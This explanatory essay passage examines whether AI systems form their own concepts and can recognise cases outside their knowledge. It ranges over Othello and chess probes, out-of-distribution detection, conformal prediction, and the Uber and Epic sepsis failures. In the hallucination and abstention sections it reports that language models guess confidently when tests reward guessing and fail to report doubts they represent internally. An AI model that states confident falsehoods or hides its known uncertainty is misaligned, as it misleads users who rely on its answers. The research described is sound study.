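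Similar disagreements had come up earlier over a board game and a city. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, without describing the board to it. The network learned to predict legal moves almost without error. Li and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that try to read a particular fact from a network's activations, much as Shi and colleagues' add-on had read unlisted diseases from an X-ray network. The probes could identify which squares were empty and which player's disc was on each of the others. When the researchers altered the activations as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

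Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe worked if it looked for "my disc" and "your disc" instead of "black" and "white". The network's concept differed slightly from the obvious human one, so a researcher who looked only for black and white could have underestimated how clearly the network represented the board.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024), by contrast, suggests that a network can give good directions without having learned an accurate map. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. When forced to take even occasional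 detours, a network trained on the shortest routes often failed to recover, while one trained on random wandering coped much better. This failure may be due as much to the training data as to the network, since the shortest routes include little of what happens after a wrong turn.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues ran a different test with Othello. They invented arbitrary rules that label every board 0 or 1 and trained a network further on 100 examples of each rule. If the network relies on the board position, it should give the same label to two orders of play that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70, and one with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71.

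The trained transformer was also worse than the untrained one at giving different labels to different boards. One reason seems to be that it treated boards with the same legal next moves as alike. Some networks that Vafa and colleagues trained to draw the board made the same kind of mistake. They put discs of the wrong colour on it but still got the set of legal moves right, which is all a network needs if its only task is to predict a legal move.

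Yet the results of Vafa and colleagues also contain evidence that the networks had learned something more general. They trained the transformers further to identify which player had more discs on the board. The one that had already learned Othello moves was 96 per cent accurate, against 75 per cent for the one that had not. It also did better on two other questions about the board. Learning to predict moves therefore helped with other tasks, even though the network did not treat the board as the natural basis for every new rule.

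The studies seem to conflict mainly because their methods detect different things:

| Method | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations with a probe | Whether the network contains certain information | Whether the network uses the information, and what else it contains |
| Altering the activations | Whether the information affects the network's output | Whether it would help with another task |
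| Reconstructing a map or forcing detours | Whether the outputs fit one consistent world | Whether the network contains a better map than it uses |
| Training briefly on a new task | Whether a concept guides what the network learns next | Whether different training would have brought the concept out |

A network can have an internal representation of the Othello board that researchers can read, and use it to choose moves, yet not rely on it when learning an arbitrary new rule. People's knowledge can be uneven in the same way. Many commuters know every turn on the way to work but would draw a poor map of the area.

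The Othello result is a problem for the framing claim in either case, because the network came to represent squares and discs although nobody supplied them. It did not need to represent the parts of the board that did not affect the next move. Similarly, the orbit networks did not need to represent force until Liu and colleagues took away most of the past positions.

### Chess concepts that people did not have

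These experiments covered only concepts that people already knew, because a probe can only test for something the researcher has thought of. Researchers could look for new concepts in AlphaZero because it had learned chess without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first looked for familiar concepts and found that many corresponded closely to patterns in its network. This is strong evidence that a machine can arrive at human concepts independently.

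Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, then searched for concepts that human players lacked. They started with positions in which AlphaZero's search had preferred one line of play to another. Let $z^{+}$ be the network's activations along the preferred line and $z^{-}$ its activations along the rejected one. They looked for a list of weights $v$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that for many such pairs

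$$v \cdot z^{+} \;\geq\; v \cdot z^{-}$$

A list of weights that satisfies this condition picks out something the preferred lines have in common. It is a candidate concept, though it has no name or definition.

Many candidates would be useless, so Schut and colleagues kept only those that could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that were good examples of a candidate. The candidate passed if the weaker version then chose the same moves as the full AlphaZero more often in other positions of that kind. They also checked for novelty, counting a concept as new if the network's activation patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than those from human games could.

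In the final stage, four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four did better on the second set. This is limited evidence that the concepts can be taught, because only four players took part, the two sets contained different puzzles, and the study describes no control group. Some of the improvement could have come from easier puzzles or from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play.

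The novelty check is also limited because it shows only that a pattern is poorly represented in recorded human games. A grandmaster could have had the idea and never played it. Even so, the study is some of the best evidence against a strict form of the framing claim. AlphaZero had distinctions that nobody had given it, including some that human players had apparently not worked out in centuries of play, and the grandmasters' results suggest that people could learn to use them. All of these distinctions were within chess, and people identified them and turned them into lessons.

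Other machine concepts may be harder to share. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The network may replace human concepts with its own as it works towards a move. Alternatively, it may keep them in a form that the researchers' method can't detect, just as the black-and-white probes in Othello did not fully capture a network that distinguished "mine" from "yours".

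### Whose concepts they resemble

Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts should be closer to people's than those of a chess program. Changde Du and colleagues tested this in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025). They gave models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. With an apple, a pear and a hammer the answer is easy, but with a hammer, a wooden spoon and a tree it depends on whether one is thinking about tools or wood. Du and colleagues used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects to work out 66 dimensions that explained how the models grouped things. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they resembled the dimensions that explain people's choices.

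In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with data from classic psychology experiments on categories. The models sorted items into much the same broad groups as people did, but they were worse at capturing how typical an item is of its group. Most people, for instance, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues suggest that the models compress information more efficiently, while people keep details that make their categories less tidy but more useful in varied situations.

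These comparisons test whether people and models share concepts, but not whether models could have formed them without people. A language model has read many sentences that call a robin a bird. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so its concepts are better evidence on that question, though they cover only chess.

Human concepts also vary. In *Ontologies in Design* (2025), Nava Haghighi and colleagues at Stanford University examined the assumptions about what exists in chatbots' answers. When asked what a human is, the chatbots described a biological individual. They presented the view that people are essentially connected to each other and their surroundings only when the researchers asked for alternatives. The chatbots also divided Western philosophy into detailed schools while grouping many other traditions under broad labels. The follow-up answers show that the chatbots could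 describe the alternative, so the problem was which ontology they used by default. A user who shares that default will have no reason to ask for another one. Smith's point that registration depends on people's interests and culture applies to the machine's users as well as to the machine.

The language models in these studies came out in 2025 or earlier, and most are considerably older, so the details may not hold for current models. Astra's shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games is newer evidence, but it shows only the categories that Astra wrote down.

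### Goals that depend on old concepts

When a machine revises its ontology, its goals can lose their meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an ontological crisis. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and they define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later replaces classical physics with quantum theory, its new model of the world may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. The new model then describes the room better, but the goal is no longer clearly defined in it.

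His proposed remedy is to translate the new ontology back into the old one. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the squares in between look the same. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the translation that made the two models agree as closely as possible about what the agent would see and where each step would take it. The result was roughly this matrix, in which each column stands for a square in the new corridor and gives the probability that it corresponds to each square in the old one:

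$$\phi \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The old goal gave a value of 1 to the last square and 0 to the others. Multiplying it by the matrix gives the new goal:

$$(0,\,0,\,0,\,1)\,\phi = (0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,1)$$

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as anyone would expect. But suppose the original goal had been to stand on the second square from the left. The same calculation gives

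$$(0,\,1,\,0,\,0)\,\phi \approx (0,\,1,\,0.5,\,0,\,0)$$

Now the agent gives the middle square half the value of the second, although nobody wanted it to be only partly in the right place. Whether the middle square should count depends on why somebody wanted the agent on the second square. The goal did not include that reason, and the layout of the corridor is not enough to settle the question.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models. He also considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same whatever ontology the agent adopts. He rejects this because people care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

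The hospital program could have the same problem if it could revise its list of diseases. Suppose its goal in 2019 was to reduce deaths from pneumonia, and it then adopted COVID-19 as a separate category. Some deaths it would previously have counted as pneumonia would now count as COVID-19, so on a literal reading of its goal, the system would have made progress without saving anybody.

A current language model would probably avoid this mistake, because it receives its goals in ordinary language and has read a great deal about what hospitals are for. Its concepts are close enough to human ones to handle an easy case, but it would have less guidance when human concepts are themselves in doubt. This happened in the middle of the 20th century, when ventilators let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. Until then, doctors trying to keep a patient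 alive had rarely had to choose whether heartbeat or brain function defined being alive. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values at such moments. In this case, people had to decide what had mattered about being alive, and some still disagree.

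## Whether a system can tell that a case is outside what it knows

Even a machine that can't revise its categories would be safer to use if it could recognise when a case doesn't fit them and either decline to decide or pass the case to someone else. Researchers call this abstention.

A system may need any of several abilities to abstain when it should, and it may have one without the others. If the 2019 hospital program receives an X-ray of a patient with a metal plate in the chest, it needs to detect that the input is unusual. If the scan is ordinary but its signs are ambiguous, it needs to report that it can't determine whether the patient has tuberculosis or pneumonia. If the patient has COVID-19 and the scan looks like any other viral pneumonia, it needs to identify that its list of diagnoses is incomplete.

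### Confidence far from the data

Many classifiers become more confident as cases become stranger. Suppose a program distinguishes pneumonia from normal lungs by a single number $x$, which measures how white the lungs look. A logistic model, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies $x$ by a weight it has learned and converts the result into a probability. If the weight is 1, then

$$P(\text{pneumonia}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

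Suppose every training scan had a value between −2 and 2. At 2, the program gives an 88 per cent probability of pneumonia. Metal looks bright white on an X-ray, so the scan of the patient with the plate might have a value of 10. The program would then give a 99.995 per cent probability of pneumonia, although none of its training scans were like this one.

The program learned that whiter lungs are more likely to have pneumonia, and its formula extends that trend without limit. The same kind of extrapolation correctly predicted how far a stone falls in four seconds, but it can also be wrong. The program's confidence depends only on how far $x$ is from the boundary between the two labels, so it doesn't indicate whether the extrapolation is right.

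Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a similar result for a common type of neural network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for every label changes along a straight line. If somebody multiplies all the numbers in an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, the input eventually enters an outer region and stays there. The gap between the scores of two labels is then

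$$f_1(\alpha x) - f_2(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_1 - v_2)\cdot x + (a_1 - a_2)$$

where the $v$s and $a$s are constants for that region. The gap grows with $\alpha$, so the network's confidence in the leading label approaches 100 per cent. This happens in almost every direction. An obvious remedy is to have the program answer "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 90 per cent, but that wouldn't catch these inputs, because the network is extremely confident about them.

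The theorem has limited scope. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an image can't move infinitely far from the training data, although researchers had already found networks that were very confident about unrelated images. The theorem also doesn't cover language models, because their networks include other kinds of operation. Some classifiers avoid the problem. Hein and colleagues showed that a network whose scores depend on the distance to its training examples gives every label about the same probability when the input is far from all of them.

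They also reduced the problem in ordinary networks by training them to make low-confidence predictions on images of random noise. The networks' confidence on unrelated photographs then fell too, and they classified familiar images about as accurately as before. But a scan of a new lung disease looks much more like the training scans than noise does, so this result doesn't show that the method would work in the hospital.

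### When detection cannot be learned

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging inputs unlike those the training distribution would produce, while still classifying the familiar ones. A detector usually gives each input a score for how familiar it looks and flags those below a threshold. The task is difficult because the training data contain no examples of the inputs the detector has to flag.

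Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) whether any method could be guaranteed to work, and gave a fuller answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection "learnable" if, as the training set grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest that its type of detector could achieve. This has to hold for every combination of familiar and new cases under consideration.

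"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that detection isn't learnable in general if new cases can look like familiar ones. Suppose a certain pattern appears in 20 per cent of ordinary pneumonia scans and 60 per cent of scans of a new disease. If the new disease accounts for 1 per cent of patients, about 97 per cent of those with the pattern have ordinary pneumonia, so the detector should accept their scans. If it accounts for half of patients, three-quarters of those with the pattern have the new disease, so the detector should flag them. The training data contain no cases of the new disease, so they are the same in both situations, and no detector trained on them can make the best choice in both.

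Detection can be unlearnable even when new cases never look like familiar ones, because the detector has to draw a boundary around the familiar cases without knowing where the new ones will fall. Fang and colleagues proved that learning to do this is impossible in general if the available detectors have limited flexibility and can accept an unlimited number of different inputs. The result is discouraging because limited flexibility is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable.

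Other conditions make detection possible. In one setting, a system can learn it if and only if a single detector can do nearly as well as possible both at accepting familiar cases and at flagging every kind of new case that might occur. Fang and colleagues say this can happen when new images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, much as Wolpert's theorem rules out one learning method that is best for every problem.

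These theorems set a high standard, since they require the same amount of data to suffice in every situation. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note that detection works reasonably well in practice and show that several of the impossible cases become possible under a weaker definition without this requirement. Nabulsi and colleagues' X-ray network fits both findings. It flagged tuberculosis well without having been trained on it, but did much worse with COVID-19, where scans often look normal.

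Even a good detector can be hard to use when new cases are rare. Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a new disease, and the detector flags 95 per cent of such scans and 5 per cent of familiar ones. For every 1,000 scans, it will flag about 50 familiar ones and one new one. Doctors who keep finding nothing new in the flagged scans may stop looking carefully before they reach the one that shows the new disease.

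### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of flagging unusual inputs, and it guarantees how often the list will contain the correct one. It can be added to almost any classifier, using calibration cases whose answers are known and which the classifier did not train on.

Suppose the hospital has nine calibration scans. It scores the program's error on each one, for example as 1 minus the probability the program assigned to the correct label. The largest of the nine scores becomes the cutoff. For a new patient, the program lists every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If the new case is of the same kind as the other nine, the correct label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. It has a one in ten chance of being the highest, so the list contains the correct label at least 90 per cent of the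 time.

The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, though a bad one will produce long lists. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new case and the calibration cases is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if patients start arriving with a new illness.

Suppose a fifth of patients now come from a clinic with an unfamiliar scanner, and for them the list contains the correct label only 30 per cent of the time. Overall coverage falls from 90 per cent to

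$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

If that fifth had COVID-19 instead, their lists could never contain the correct label, and coverage would fall to 72 per cent. The program would still report 90 per cent in both cases, and the hospital would discover the error only by checking later diagnoses. The list may not look suspicious either. For the patient with the metal plate, the logistic model would probably list only pneumonia.

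Language models pose a further problem, because nobody can score every possible answer to an open question. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to decide whether the model should answer at all. It uses the model's confidence, adjusted by signals inside the network that indicate how far the answer draws on the model's knowledge. This significantly improved the accuracy of the answers the model gave, but 25 per cent of them were still wrong.

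### Why language models guess

When a language model doesn't know something, it often produces a confident falsehood, known as a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

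Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to both stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to match the probabilities of its training text. This works well for spelling and grammar, which follow patterns, but knowing a million birthdays doesn't help anyone work out another. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the proportion of facts that appear only once in the text to estimate how much the text leaves out. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a pre-trained model will hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. This assumes error-free training text, so the rate should be higher with real text, which contains errors.

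This can happen even if the model is well calibrated, meaning that statements it gives a 70 per cent probability are true about 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI found that its 2023 model, GPT-4, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning. A calibrated model that has no information about someone's birthday would give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. But when it writes an answer, it has to pick one date, and the reader doesn't see how low that date's probability was.

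Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, even a random guess at a birthday has a small chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who choose the model with the highest score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses. This doesn't show how much of the guessing the incentive causes, since developers can also reward a model for saying "I don't know" during training.

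Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model what a mistake will cost. If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, then a model with probability $p$ of being right expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering with 60 per cent confidence has an expected score of −0.6, and the model should abstain.

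*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) reports a test of four leading models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 factual questions after being told the penalty for a wrong answer. They abstained more when the penalty was larger, but not enough. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher.

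In one simple check, a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent. But when Kalai and colleagues told Gemini that it would lose one point for each mistake, the same check raised its average score from 0.46 to 0.55. A model that makes the same mistake twice will still pass the check.

Whether hallucinations are inevitable depends on what counts as one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never state a falsehood. It would still fail to answer many questions correctly, so the reply seems compatible with the proof.

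### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions whose answers a model could not know. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Others have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

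The tests covered 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Results ranged from near-perfect abstention on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost no abstention on a medical set. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the versions without it. These two models often invented missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing more reasoning generally made abstention worse. Instructions that encouraged abstention helped but did not solve the problem.

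The doubt in the reasoning suggests that a model may detect a problem without reporting it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not. The signals in Shi and colleagues' X-ray network also contained traces of diseases that its outputs could not report. If models can detect problems they don't report, better training could fix part of this failure without teaching them anything new about the world.

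*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and used a small language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. Its judgements matched human ones 88 per cent of the time. The figures are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the effect of reasoning training fits Kalai and colleagues' account. Reasoning training rewards correct final answers, and a model that asks for the dog's weight hasn't given a final answer.

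### Measurements from 2026

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test launched in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models. Its factual questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero. Overall scores can range from −100 to 100.

In the spring of 2026 GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57 per cent of its answers correct, but it came only third overall, with a score of 20, according to Artificial Analysis. A score of 20 means that about 37 per cent of its answers were wrong, so it admitted ignorance on very few of the questions it couldn't answer. By October the best score was 54, on a revised test from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy. The figures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* imply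 roughly these results for two leading models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at recognising which ones it couldn't answer. Fable scored 54 and Carbon 46. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one and the models answered in the same way, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable close to zero. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does, which is usually greater in a hospital than in a quiz.

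The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining to answer, out of all those it doesn't get right. The lowest in October was 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Argon. This number can mislead on its own, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, the lowest rate was 1 per cent, for a model with about a billion parameters that probably declined to answer most questions.

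These results show that some current models can often admit that they don't know a fact. But every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the same models would ask for the dog's weight.

### Questions with the wrong categories

The hospital program's hardest case is the COVID-19 patient whose scan looks like ordinary viral pneumonia. A detector of unusual inputs may miss the scan, and a well-calibrated model may justifiably assign a high probability to the listed diseases, since nearly every similar scan in its training data came from a patient with one of them. To do better, a system would have to allow for diseases that are not on its list.

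The false-premise questions in *AbstentionBench* come closest to testing this, but most false premises are mistakes within familiar categories. Someone who asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, for example, is only wrong about how many he won. Kirichenko and colleagues also mention earlier tests that used multiple-choice questions without the correct option. Those tests are more like the hospital's list, but a model may know the missing answer from its training.

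Chemists in the 18th century explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. If asked how much phlogiston charcoal contains, a current language model will probably say that phlogiston doesn't exist, but its training data includes many books that say so, so the answer is weak evidence that it can recognize a faulty concept on its own. A vintage language model, trained only on text from before chemists abandoned the idea, would be a better subject. Researchers could give it measurements that were hard to explain with the theory, such as the weight some metals gain when they burn, and see whether it questioned the concept or only estimated the amount of phlogiston.

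A test for current systems could use simulated hospital records in which an invented disease has begun to spread. The system would have to give each patient one of three diagnoses, without being told that the list might be incomplete. The records would need to include treatments, laboratory tests and patient outcomes, since the scans alone might show no sign of the disease. Half the sets of records should contain no new disease, or a system that always objected to the list would pass. Even a system that did well could miss a disease whose patients resembled the others in every recorded respect, which fits Fauriat's argument that no reasoner can fully check its own frame.

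## Failures in driving, medicine and missile warning

Real failures usually have several causes, though researchers can simulate a hospital in which only one thing goes wrong. A machine may make a serious mistake because it lacked data, it used the wrong categories, its engineers built it badly, or its managers deployed it carelessly. Only the first two causes bear directly on the reach and framing claims, so it's worth separating the causes before citing a failure as evidence for either claim.

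### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US agency that investigates transport accidents reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

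| Seconds before impact | Herzberg's classification | Path the software predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | not moving |
| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
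| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted where an object would go from its recent positions and from a goal, which was usually set by its category. A vehicle's goal was normally to continue along its lane. Objects in the "other" category had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Pedestrians had no explicit goal either unless they were near a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted that Herzberg would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her movement, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks.

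The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's category. This mattered a great deal, because one position gives no indication of speed. Suppose Herzberg was walking at 1.4 metres per second, a typical pace. If $y_t$ is her distance across the road at second $t$, two positions a second apart are enough to predict where she will be three seconds later:

$$y_{t+3} \approx y_t + 3\,(y_t - y_{t-1}) = y_t + 4.2\ \text{metres}$$

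That is more than the width of a typical traffic lane. The prediction works equally well for a pedestrian, a bicycle or an unknown object, so the software could have calculated that she was heading into the car's path without the right category, as long as it treated her as the same object when her category changed. A driver who takes a distant shape for a car and then for a cyclist still knows which way it has been moving. Uber's software had a faulty ontology in this respect, and no amount of extra driving data would have corrected it without a design change.

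The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding a crash would already have required harder braking than its limits allowed. It then held off braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. Only after that second did it sound an alert to the operator and plan to slow down gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

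The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. It was travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph), and police estimated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance was therefore

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 9.0} \approx 21\ \text{metres}$$

This ignores the fraction of a second that brakes take to act, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed than the actual 39 mph.

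The operator could have prevented the crash much earlier. She had been looking down for five of the last six seconds, and for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including the company's failure to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut back from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash.

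Whenever Uber's software was driving the Volvo, it also switched off the car's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With its own braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

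The software's categories and the rules attached to them failed, and managers had removed or neglected the safeguards that might have compensated. A shortage of data explains little of the crash, since the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changed. The company claimed that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, but its engineers already knew about this crash when they made the change. The case supports the framing claim for that system, since people had to find and repair the fault, but the repair was ordinary engineering, so the case isn't evidence of a limit on machines in general.

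### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to many US hospitals, sells a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, released in 2018.

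Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives an AUC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so doctors who checked each flagged patient once would have found about one case of sepsis for every eight patients.

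Doctors had already noticed many of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed. According to Healthcare Innovation, 60 per cent of the patients it missed still received antibiotics in time. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The poor results seem to have come largely from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, but hospitals want help with the cases clinicians haven't recognised yet.

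A later study supports this explanation. The model could identify a high-risk patient 87 per cent of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, according to the University of Michigan (2024). This fell to 62 per cent when they used only data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only predictions from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, which they do when they suspect a serious infection, the model gave higher risk scores to just 53 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis. The scores apparently reflected the doctors' suspicions, so Felin and Holweg's description of AI as backward-looking seems about right, at least in this case.

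Epic disputed the 2021 findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model as a hospital would, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The point about the threshold is fair, since a higher one would have produced fewer alerts, but it would also have missed even more cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. The 183 patients matter, but finding them took 6,971 alerts, or about 38 for each patient.

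Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, which each hospital can adjust to its own records, and an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 instead of the billing codes. Becker's Hospital Review quotes Epic as saying that this definition didn't exist when it developed the first version.

The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Better labels and local data therefore fixed much of what had looked like a basic inability to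 predict sepsis before doctors suspected it.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of patients with an alert had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic says the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases.

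The category itself is still unsettled. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits:

| Definition | Main use | Cases of sepsis | AUC of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | rating hospitals' quality of care | 2,366 | 0.94 |
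| Adult Sepsis Event | public health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients and the model's scores were the same in all three rows, but the number of cases more than doubled from one definition to another. Doctors haven't agreed on what counts as a case, so a model can't learn this from their records. A model could perhaps help by identifying groups of patients who respond differently to treatment, but Epic's model had a different task.

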